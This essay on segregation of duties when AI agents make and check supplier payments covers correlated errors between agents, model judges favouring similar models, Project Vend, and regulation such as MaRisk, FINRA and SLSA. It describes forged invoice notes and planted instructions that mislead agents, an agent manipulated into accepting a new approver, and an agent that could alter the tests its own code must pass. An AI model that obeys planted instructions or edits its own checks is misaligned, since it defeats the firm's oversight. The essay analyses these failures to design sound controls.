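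The approver also needs enough time, but none of these experiments varied the time available while keeping the task the same. The Sydney nurses spent several minutes on each check, but the required checks did not reduce errors. Extra time probably helps only if the approver uses it to consult a source he would otherwise have skipped. The firm can decide how many requests to send him based on how long such a check takes, rather than on how many requests the agent produces.

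An approver also needs enough standing to use his right to refuse. The clerks at Barings had no standing against Leeson, and Schickora's officials often gave way despite having a veto. The production manager should be able to refuse a payment without losing a bonus or having to justify himself to the person who wants it made. The dice game supports separating his pay from the outcome, though some people still lied when their pay was fixed. There is no comparable evidence on how an approver's rank affects the way he checks an agent.

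The firm can test the approver with planted errors, as the researchers did with the nurses. The approval service occasionally inserts a false proposal, such as a real invoice with a changed account number, and records whether he refuses it. The payment service must recognise these proposals and block payment even if he approves them. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since an approver who catches absurd amounts may still miss a wrong digit in an account number.

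A short test can be misleading. If the manager misses a fraction *q* of errors, his chance of catching all *m* planted ones is (1 − *q*)^*m*. An approver who misses one error in ten has a 35% chance of catching all ten errors in a ten-error test. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 planted errors, or about three every two working days for a month. The nurse simulation shows that planted errors can measure how much a checker misses, but it did not test whether knowing about them makes people more careful. If the manager fails the test, the firm knows that his approval adds little, and can reduce his workload or give the check to someone who works from different documents.

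## A second AI agent as the checker

If the production manager misses too many planted errors, or has 400 requests waiting, the factory could give the check to another AI agent, which can read every request at little cost. Separating duties among people works because a second person catches honest mistakes, and because a thief needs an accomplice, who may report him. These reasons may not hold for two models, which may make the same mistakes and have no jobs to lose.

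### Invoices that both agents get wrong

Suppose the paying agent gets a fraction *p*₁ of invoices wrong, and the checking agent would get a fraction *p*₂ wrong if it processed them itself. The chance that both are wrong on the same invoice is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *r* is the correlation of their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they get exactly the same invoices wrong. For 10,000 invoices and an error rate of 10% for each agent, the formula gives these results:

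| *r* | Errors that escape | Errors the checker catches | Correct invoices it rejects | Total it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the checker accepts any error it would have made itself. At *r* = 0.5, it accepts 55% of the maker's errors, although it would get 90% of all invoices right on its own. A firm that tests only the checker's accuracy will therefore overestimate how many errors the checker catches.

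When the two error rates are equal, *r* equals *c*, the fraction of mistakes with a shared cause in the earlier example of the outdated price list.

In daily use, the firm sees the flags but not the errors the checker misses. If the firm changes the checker and flags fall from 1,800 to 900, the finance manager may think the agents are doing better work. In the table, the same drop comes with more than five times as many undetected errors.

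A more accurate checker helps, but it helps less if its errors are correlated with the first agent's. If the checker's error rate is 2% and its errors are unrelated to the first agent's, only 20 of the 10,000 invoices go out wrong. A modest correlation of 0.2 raises this to 104, about as many as with a checker whose errors are unrelated but five times as frequent. The number can't exceed 200, because the checker gets only 200 invoices wrong.

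### How much models' mistakes overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

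Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation *r* depends on how often both fail on the same question. The percentages matter if the checker works out its own answer and an ordinary program compares it with the maker's, because two different wrong account numbers would reveal an error. If 60% of the 550 joint errors in the table were identical, this comparison would miss 330 of them instead of all 550. If the checker only reads the maker's answer and judges it acceptable, all 550 would still go undetected.

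A third test comes closer to measuring *r*. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, each model's gaps from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the other's. With 0.65 in the formula, 685 of the 10,000 invoices would get through. This is only a rough guide, because a rating is not a yes-or-no decision. The correlation may also be too high, because if a human rater misjudged a résumé, both models would appear to be wrong in the same direction.

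Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee different errors. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what overlap does when one model grades another. They started from an older measure called error consistency:

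*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected value is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If the two error rates are equal, *k* equals *r*. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the models' confidence in each answer.

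Nine models then judged free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct solution. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This was partly because the similar models were more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

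Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models favour their own output. Goel and colleagues found that models also favour the output of other models that make similar mistakes, so barring a model from grading itself doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic's September 2026 index of AI-led research may have been susceptible to this bias, since the company used its own models as raters.

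A judge also tends to underrate a maker that is better than itself. Kim and colleagues graded models on whether their answers matched a judge model's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because a correct answer was marked wrong when the judge's own answer was incorrect. If the factory upgrades the paying agent but keeps the old checker, the checker may reject more correct invoices.

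In both studies, more capable models had more similar errors. On Helm, a pair of models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average picked the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. Better models make fewer mistakes, so two good ones may still let fewer errors through than two poor ones. But the second model helps less as the remaining errors become more alike.

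A newer test on legal questions had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because it was known to be the best only after the test and the weaker models' votes counted equally.

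At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. On the rest, they either disagreed or were all correct. This suggests using disagreement among several models to find the cases a person should decide. The person's workload would depend on how often the models disagree.

The models in these tests answered questions from a fixed text. They didn't check payments, open contracts or look up deliveries. The models in the two 2025 studies are also old now. The general finding that models share errors is well supported, but a factory can't get its own value of *r* from these papers.

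### Giving the checker different errors

The easiest change is to use a model from another family, which is worth doing but removes only part of the overlap in wrong answers. On the HuggingFace questions, a shared developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by about 8. Changing both would lower a pair's rate from roughly 54% to 40%, which is still three times the random rate.

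Giving the checker different evidence should help more with an error like the forged note than using a different model. If both agents read the invoice, a model from another company may find the forged note just as convincing as the paying agent does. If the checker receives only the purchase order, the delivery note and last year's contract, it will give the old account number even if it is a copy of the paying agent, because the forged number doesn't appear in those documents. The studies of correlated errors don't measure the size of this effect, because they gave every model the same question.

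Some checks, such as comparing the account number on the payment with the one in the contract, need only an ordinary program. The program makes mistakes too, such as rejecting a valid number because someone typed it with spaces, but they have little to do with the ways a model misreads an invoice. However, it checks only what someone thought to include, so it would miss a charge for a kind of pump the factory has never used, which a model might catch.

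The checker also shouldn't see the maker's reasoning. If it reads "supplier has changed banks, confirmed by note on invoice", it gets both the mistake and a reason to accept it, much like the nurse who hears the dose before she checks it. If a thief plants an instruction in an invoice and the paying agent quotes it in its reasoning, that instruction could reach the checker too. A firm can't assume the checker will be sceptical, because the small model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested accepted most of the agent claims that a human found unsupported.

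The approval service can send the checker its documents and ask for the payee, account number and amount. An ordinary program then compares the answers with the proposal, so the checker never has to judge whether the paying agent's explanation sounds right.

The factory can measure the overlap on its own invoices. Suppose staff have established the correct payment for 1,000 old invoices, and both agents process them separately. The paying agent gets 100 wrong and the checker gets 80 wrong, including 50 that the paying agent also got wrong. Then *r* is about 0.52, and the checker would have accepted up to half of the paying agent's errors. That share is more useful than *r* for deciding how far to rely on the checker. The factory should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

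It should also add forged notes to the test, because old invoices may contain few or none. A checker can do well on ordinary mistakes and still accept every forgery, and an average over 1,000 invoices would hide this.

### Checking every invoice

Even a checker with correlated errors can be useful because it can check everything. A controller who re-performs ten of 40 payments has a 25% chance of picking the single bad one. A checking agent that accepts 55% of the maker's errors but looks at all 40 payments has a 45% chance of catching an average error. This comparison assumes that the controller never misses an error in her sample. The agent's chance of catching the forged note could be close to zero if it reads the same invoice, so the controller's phone call is still necessary.

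Combining the two saves time. At three minutes each, a person would need 500 hours to check 10,000 invoices. If the checking agent flags 900 of them, as in the table at *r* = 0.5, she needs 45 hours. Half of the flags will be false alarms, and the agent will miss 550 errors. She should also check a sample of the invoices that the agent accepted, because otherwise the firm would never learn about the missed errors.

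Running the agent costs little compared with a salary. In the L3M tests, having a second model review every shell command increased token use by about half. An agent can also apply the same questions to the last invoice of the day as to the first. It can compare each line of a long run record with the report, which few controllers would have time to do.

Professional guidance accepts this use. COSO lists "multi-model validation" among five approaches for making controls over generative AI reliable. It describes the approach as comparing outputs across independent models or with "deterministic benchmark algorithms", which are ordinary programs with fixed rules. The other four approaches are human review, performance tests on known cases, continuous monitoring for anomalies, and validation by an outside party. COSO lets the firm choose the combination based on the risk and the other controls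 in place. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) places multi-model validation among "evolving testing approaches", a fair description because its reliability still varies so much with the models chosen.

The important word in COSO's description is "independent", but the list includes no test for independence. A firm could buy two products that have different names but run on the same underlying model. The joint test on old invoices would distinguish such a pair from two independent products.

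COSO also advises firms to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. At the factory, the clerk who runs the paying agent therefore shouldn't write the checker's instructions. If she did, she could tell the checker to ignore changes to one supplier's bank details, and the two agents would be no more separate than Dana's two logins.

### MASAI and the second reading of mammograms

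The best measurement of an AI system taking over part of a second person's work comes from breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a procedure that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

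In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists viewed these marks only after reading the unmarked images. In the first 80,000 examinations, this reduced readings per woman from about 2.1 to about 1.2.

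*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

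| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out a 20% or greater increase in interval cancers with AI, and it narrowly did. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the observed difference could easily have arisen by chance. The sensitivity result is stronger evidence of an improvement.

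The improvement may have come from the risk scores and marks rather than from the new division of readings. MASAI tested both together, so it can't show what would happen if a hospital dropped the second radiologist and gave the first one no risk scores or marks.

MASAI also kept a radiologist on every examination. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to using a machine as the second party. According to the same review, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09). The radiologists did not know the AI's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. A high AI score sent the images to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them, so the AI could flag images on its own, but people made the final decision.

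Several conditions made these results possible, and a payments agent would meet few of them. The AI in MASAI had one narrow task and did not prepare the images it read. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier images with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Using those missed cancers is a direct way to make the machine's errors different from the radiologists'. A checking agent could learn from payments that the paying agent got wrong, but few firms have many such examples.

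MASAI shows that a machine can safely replace some second readings of mammograms when someone has measured its errors against the truth. The researchers used tissue samples and the cancer registry to find out who had cancer over two years of follow-up. A firm that wants the same assurance for its payments has to measure its checking agent's errors itself, and some of those errors are hard to find. A factory that pays the wrong account may hear about it from the supplier, but it may never discover a slightly inflated invoice. Payments are also open to deliberate fraud in a way that mammograms are not, because a thief can study how the agent reacts and change an invoice until the agent accepts it.

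### Seymour Cash and Claudius

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in which one agent supervised another. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claudius, a version of Claude, run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. Claudius set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees and often tried to talk it into bad deals. In the first phase, it sold goods at a loss and gave many discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that used the same model. In one message, the manager told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

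Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or about 89% of the total. As with human approvers, the approval rate alone doesn't show how good the decisions were, because Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved a refusal.

Under the manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price of an item, while Anthropic notes that refunds and credits gave up all of the revenue. Anyone who judged the manager only by the number of discounts it approved would have thought it strict. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager, and says that the two agents shared many blind spots because they were the same model.

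In one case, an engineer proposed fixing a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, with one side later paying the other any difference from the market price. Claudius saw no problem, and its manager, Seymour Cash, called the idea brilliant. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. The second agent had approved the first agent's mistake, and a person had to catch it.

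The manager's authority was also fragile. When staff voted on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that his whole department had voted a certain way. Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague was the new chief executive, and the experimenters had to restore Seymour Cash. The four-eyes principle offers no protection if an agent can be talked into accepting a new approver, so the list of approvers should be kept in a system the agent can't change.

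Anthropic credits other changes with more of the improvement. It required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with research tools before answering a request, which made its offers more realistic. It also gave custom clothing and gifts to a third agent, Clothius, and believes the clear separation of roles helped. That change divided the work by product line, and each agent still handled its own sales from start to finish, so it isn't evidence about segregation of duties.

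The results of Project Vend, an office experiment, can't show how much the manager helped or harmed, because there was no comparison shop without one, Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions along the way, and employees gradually tired of testing the shop. As a precaution, Claudius never had access to a payment interface, so a human always checked before it bought anything.

### Neither agent has a job to lose

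An employee who wants to steal has to offer a share to the colleague who checks his work and risk that she reports him. An AI agent gets no share of the money and loses no wages if it is caught, so a firm can't rely on the threat of exposure to keep two agents honest.

Two agents can also defeat a control without conspiring. If they run on the same model and read the same forged note, they can both accept it. The result is the same as if they had colluded, but an investigation would find no messages between them.

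A second agent gives less protection against a thief outside the firm if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose a forged invoice deceives one agent 30% of the time. Two agents with unrelated errors would both accept it 9% of the time, but two that always err together would accept it 30% of the time. The thief may also get more attempts against agents than against people. An employee who refuses to help him may tell her manager, while an agent that rejects a forged invoice may only return it as "unsupported", and he can then send another. If he sent ten different invoices and each attempt were independent, his chance of at least one success would be 61% against the agents with unrelated errors and 97% against those that always err together.

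Tips exposed many of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and a firm that replaces the second employee with an agent loses someone who might have reported a fraud. To compensate, the approval service should send every rejected change of bank details to the controller, with the invoice attached, and block further changes for that supplier until she has investigated. The thief then risks discovery on his first failed attempt.

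In *Does Your AI Need a Boss*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues propose adapting the way companies supervise employees to AI agents. When an agent exceeds its authority, a firm can restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or shut it down permanently. These measures resemble discipline, but they work mainly by removing the fault. Dismissing a dishonest cashier also warns the other cashiers, but other copies of a suspended agent's model will behave as before unless somebody changes them too.

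They also recommend realistic and adversarial tests for agents with significant authority. A firm can give a copy of the checker 1,000 forged invoices in one night, count how many it accepts, and fix its instructions before any money is at risk. Testing a clerk this way would be impractical and probably insulting. However, the count applies only to the version tested and the kinds of forgery the testers thought of.

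The original deterrent, the risk of losing a job, still works on the people in the chain, including the clerk who runs the agent that makes payments, whoever sets the checker's instructions, and the manager who decides that no person needs to look. But it works only if the firm can tell which of them was responsible. Steve Randich, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, made a similar point at a finance conference in New York. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, he wants firms to have people who look at the results and are accountable for them, and he thinks this will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

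Treating the second agent as a second employee can obscure this. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, recommended in a draft that banks regard AI systems as "synthetic employees". It dropped the idea from its final guidance, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report. In the final text, the Board instead stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

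### Whether rules accept a machine as the second party

European law bars a second AI agent from replacing a human checker in one case. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A user of such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so one officer can't sign for both.

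The article has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement doesn't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The two-person requirement doesn't cover supplier payments, so the factory could let a machine approve them without breaching it.

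American brokers have looser guidance. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks. It advises firms to consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. It does not require a second human approver for every action. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. If the firm relies on generative AI as part of that system, its policies "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

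That wording allows a machine checker. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that brokers are beginning to explore, including some that look for fraud or monitor trades for market manipulation. Ruppert is a FINRA executive, but he states that the article neither creates new requirements for firms nor relieves them of existing ones.

The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can act as well as write. FINRA's Randich insists that obligations "don't change because of AI". Both can be right, because the rule stays the same but a broker that lets one agent approve another's trades has to show that this is reasonable supervision. That would be hard if both agents tend to miss the same errors.

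The Financial Stability Board's guidance goes further than FINRA's on human approval. The Board asks financial firms to specify when an agent must seek that approval, based on the risks of each use, and to oversee agents more closely where the stakes are higher. A bank following this advice could let a checking agent approve small payments to accounts whose details haven't changed, but require a person's approval for any new bank details.

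## Dividing duties among the people around the agent

A factory that requires a person to approve every new bank account also has to decide who that person is. The approver could be the clerk who set up the agent, the manager who requested the payment run or the controller who reconciles the books. Whether the approval is a useful check depends on the approver's other duties.

### Five roles and ten pairs

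An agent that pays the factory's suppliers leaves five roles for people:

- The configurer writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and sets its thresholds, such as the amount above which it must ask for approval. Dana, the accounts clerk, does this.
- The delegator asks for the work, and the agent acts on her authority. The finance manager does this when she tells the agent to clear the week's invoices.
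- The approver, here the production manager, accepts or refuses each payment above the limit.
- The record keeper administers the run record. The factory gives this job to its systems administrator.
- The reconciler, here the controller, compares the run record, the ledger and the bank statement.

The table shows whether one person holding both roles in each pair could cause a bad payment and also hide it, which is the usual test for incompatible duties. The answers are illustrative and don't come from a published standard.

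| One person is both | Acceptable? | What she could hide at the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Configurer and delegator | Yes, if someone else approves changes to the settings | An instruction that favours one supplier, until the approver sees the payment |
| Configurer and approver | No | A payment that skipped review because she raised the limit |
| Configurer and record keeper | No | A change of settings, by deleting its log entry |
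| Configurer and reconciler | No | An error that her own instructions caused |
| Delegator and approver | No | A payment that nobody else wanted |
| Delegator and record keeper | No | A run that she ordered and then removed from the log |
| Delegator and reconciler | No | A payment to herself that she reports as matched |
| Approver and record keeper | Only if she can't edit or delete entries | An approval that she gave late or never gave |
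| Approver and reconciler | No | An inflated invoice from a friend's firm |
| Record keeper and reconciler | Yes | Gaps in the log, though she can't start or approve a payment |

No one should hold more than one of the roles of delegator, approver and reconciler, so the factory needs at least three people. Three are enough, because Dana can configure the agent and start the payment run, the production manager can approve, and the controller can keep the run record and reconcile. Adding agents doesn't lower this minimum, because even if a second agent does the controller's matching, whoever writes its instructions decides what counts as a match.

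The division of duties works only if access rights match it. If Dana's login also lets her approve payments, she is an approver regardless of her job description. Chandrasekhar and colleagues similarly advise companies to distinguish what the system lets an agent do from what the agent has authority to do.

### Configuring the agent and approving its work

Under COSO's rule, whoever configures an AI system should not approve or review its outputs. The main reason is that the settings determine which outputs a reviewer sees.

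Suppose the reconciliation agent in COSO's example has a 95% threshold for posting a match without review, and 12 of the week's 40 matches fall below it and go to the controller. Dana lowers the threshold to 80%, and only three go to the controller. The other nine post without anyone reading them, including one for an invoice from her brother's firm. On Monday she raises the threshold back to 95%, so an auditor who checks the settings at the end of the month finds nothing unusual.

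The controller might notice that her queue was short that week, though she could also conclude that the agent had improved. If Dana reviewed the queue herself, nobody else would be able to notice.

Besides approval by several people and a sample of the results, COSO would require a log of the change and regular monitoring of the model's behavior. The approvers can refuse Dana's request. If she bypasses them, the log shows that the threshold was at 80% for three days. Checking a sample of the nine matches may turn up the brother's invoice even if the approvers saw no harm in the change. Monitoring is for changes that nobody at the factory made. For example, if the vendor updates the model and it gives higher confidence scores, more matches will clear the same 95% threshold.

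COSO also warns of "threshold creep". Five requests to lower the threshold by three points each would bring it from 95% to 80%, and each might look harmless to approvers who compare it only with the previous setting. They should therefore see the threshold the firm originally tested and the error rate at that level.

Prompts need the same treatment as thresholds. If Dana adds the sentence "treat a note on the invoice as confirmation of new bank details", the forged note will pass every time, even though the thresholds haven't changed. COSO recommends treating prompts, data connections and transformation rules as controlled settings, with a version history, an approval process and a way to restore the previous version. It also lists malicious configuration changes among the fraud scenarios firms should assess.

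In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, recommends the same separation. This is professional judgement, and neither he nor COSO offers figures on how often the people who configure agents misuse their access.

The configurer is often the person who knows the agent best and would recognise its mistakes soonest. The rule still allows her to test the agent and report its faults, but the firm has to rely on someone else's opinion of the results.

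### The person who asked for the work

The delegator seems well placed to check whether the agent did what she asked, because she knows what she wanted, but she is poorly placed to notice a mistake in her own request. If the agent pays only 39 of 40 invoices, the finance manager who assigned the work may spot the gap before anyone else does. But suppose she tells the agent to pay a $9,600 deposit on a compressor, not knowing that the production manager cancelled the order on Wednesday. The agent pays and its report matches her instruction, whereas the production manager would have refused the payment.

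The delegator also usually wants the work finished, and a refusal means more work for her. Because the agent acts on her authority, a payment that the agent prepares and she approves involves only one person.

GitHub, the largest platform for sharing and reviewing code, limits who can approve the work of Copilot, its AI coding agent. Copilot puts its work into a pull request, which someone then reviews and merges into the main code. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count toward the number of approvals a project requires, so another reviewer has to approve it. In an earlier preview, GitHub didn't let the requester approve at all. The current version is better because the requester can record an opinion without replacing the independent reviewer. The rule has no effect in projects that don't require approvals.

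Many projects on GitHub use automatic scripts, called workflows, to check the code whenever someone changes it, and these scripts may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, GitHub also doesn't run workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, though an administrator can turn this requirement off. GitHub advises particular care when Copilot proposes changes to the workflow files, because an agent that rewrites these files could alter the tests its own code has to pass.

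Since September 2026, Copilot has also been able to act as the second party. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators count Copilot's review as a required approval. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If anyone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

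The September announcement does not exclude pull requests that Copilot wrote. If Copilot's approval counts on those too, a project that requires one approval could accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved, with no human reviewer. The administrator who switches on the setting is then a configurer in COSO's sense. If she also asks Copilot for the change, she has enabled the approval of her own request.

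A stricter rule comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting software against tampering. At Level 4 of SLSA's *Source* track, at least two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes. The two can be the person who submits the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must review the final version, and their approval applies only to the branch they reviewed it for.

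Suppose Dana asks Copilot to change the factory's payment program:

| Who approves the change | GitHub, with one approval required | SLSA Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Not enough | Not enough, since only one person has agreed |
| Copilot, with the new setting on | Possibly enough | Not enough, since Copilot isn't a person |
| Omar | Enough | Enough only if Dana has reviewed the change too |
| Omar and another colleague | Enough | Enough |

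SLSA has no separate rule for the person who delegated the work, so Dana's review counts as one of the two reviews. The program gets the same protection as if she had written the code herself and Omar had reviewed it. If she asked for the change but never read it, Omar would be the only person who had read it.

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt what it calls trusted robots from policies such as two-person review. One example is Dependabot, which updates the outside software that a program uses. A trusted robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or its code. A general coding agent would be unlikely to meet these conditions. If Dana can rewrite its prompt on her own, she can influence what it does just as she could by editing its code, and so can a stranger who plants an instruction in a document it reads.

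Under SLSA, an organisation may remove past versions of its code only for legal or privacy reasons, and the system should require an administrator and at least one other trusted person to do it. The factory could protect the run record in a similar way by letting its systems administrator maintain it but requiring the controller's agreement before anyone deletes an entry.

### Reporting lines in German banks

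At Barings, Leeson was in charge of both the trades and the records. German banking rules try to prevent this by separating the managers of the two functions as well as their staff. These rules are in BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (MaRisk) (2026), a circular from Germany's financial regulator for banks that the European Central Bank doesn't supervise directly. BaFin (2026) put the current version into force on 30 June 2026 and gave banks until 1 January 2027 to meet any additional requirements.

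MaRisk bars the same employee from performing incompatible duties. The department that monitors risk must be separate from trading, and from every other department that initiates deals, up to and including the management board. The board member in charge of trading therefore can't give the risk controllers professional instructions or discipline them.

Other clauses would have made Leeson's method much harder:

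- Traders may sign for payment accounts only together with someone from a department independent of trading.
- A trader can enter deals only under his own ID. The system assigns the time and the serial number, and he can't alter them.
- People outside trading check every change or cancellation of trade data.
- Reconciliations include inactive portfolios and fictitious counterparties, and staff have to clear up anomalies in suspense accounts immediately. Account 88888 was nominally an account of this kind.

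For riskier loans, MaRisk requires approval from both the sales side and an independent back office. A committee can't outvote the back office, and if the two sides disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or refer it to a higher level. The back office must at least check that the decision is plausible, though it doesn't have to repeat the sales side's work. Its reviewer needs access to all the essential documents, so an agent's summary of the loan would not be enough on its own.

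Suppose a bank follows all these rules, but one technology department runs both the agent that enters trades and the agent that settles and checks them. Although the traders and the settlement staff report to different board members, the head of the technology department can change both agents. He could have one agent book losing trades to an obscure account and the other leave that account out of its reconciliation, without any trader or settlement clerk knowing. Even an honest department could copy the same faulty instruction into both agents.

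The conflict check for chains of agents described earlier would pass these trades, because it traces each agent to the person who gave the instruction, here a trader and a settlement clerk. If the check also listed everyone who can change the agent's settings under each duty, the head of technology would appear under both duties and the check would catch the conflict.

MaRisk requires banks to maintain the separation in computer-supported processing through suitable procedures and safeguards. One way is to have the technology department host both agents but give each side control of its own agent's instructions. The settlement department would write and approve the checking agent's prompt, and the technology department could change it only with the settlement department's consent. Two separate technology departments would be safer, but each would have fewer specialists, and a small bank might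 end up with two badly configured agents.

The factory can look for the same weakness by finding the lowest-ranking manager above both the approver and the reconciler. If the controller and the production manager have no shared boss below the chief executive, the separation is about as good as a firm of that size can have. If the controller reports to the finance manager who orders the payment runs, the controller may hesitate to question those runs.

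Job changes can also undo a separation. MaRisk requires a suitable transition period when someone moves from trading to a control department, so that they don't check their own trades. With agents, this period may need to be longer, because a trader's old deals eventually close while a prompt stays in use until somebody changes it. If the factory promotes Dana to controller, she will review the effects of her own instructions for as long as the agent follows them. Someone else should first examine and approve those instructions.

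### Compensating controls, one by one

Some offices don't have three people. GAO tells managers in that position to design an alternative control. Under MaRisk, banks with average total assets of up to €1 billion can do without the two separate votes if management itself processes and decides the riskier loans, and if this is proportionate to the size and complexity of their lending.

Under University of Colorado (2008), a department needs a written waiver for such an exception, and a named reviewer has to go through the transactions each month or examine the documents behind a sample. The reviewer records each review and may not delegate it, since that would defeat its purpose. Similarly, an owner who asks the payments agent to summarise the bank statement has delegated the review to the agent she is supposed to be checking.

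The university considers these controls less desirable than segregation because they generally work after the event. This is true of reviews, but value limits, delayed release and staging can take effect before a payment goes out.

A value limit caps the loss from errors, though it doesn't find them. The most the agent can pay out without approval is roughly the weekly limit multiplied by the number of weeks before someone reviews the payments. With a limit of $5,000 a week and a review five weeks after the first payment, that is $25,000. If the owner reviews every week, it is about $5,000. The limit has to cover all unapproved payments together, because a limit for each supplier is easy to avoid by inventing more suppliers. The owner should have the bank or payment service enforce the limit rather than rely on the agent's prompt.

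Delayed release holds a payment for a set time so that someone can cancel it. The factory could hold the first payment to any new account for five working days and write to the supplier at the address in last year's contract. If the pump supplier replies that it hasn't changed banks, the $18,400 is still in the factory's account. If nobody writes or looks, the thief gets the money when the hold ends. The factory should count the delay in working days, because a 24-hour hold on a Friday evening payment expires while the office is empty. The delay will occasionally lead to a late fee or a lost discount.

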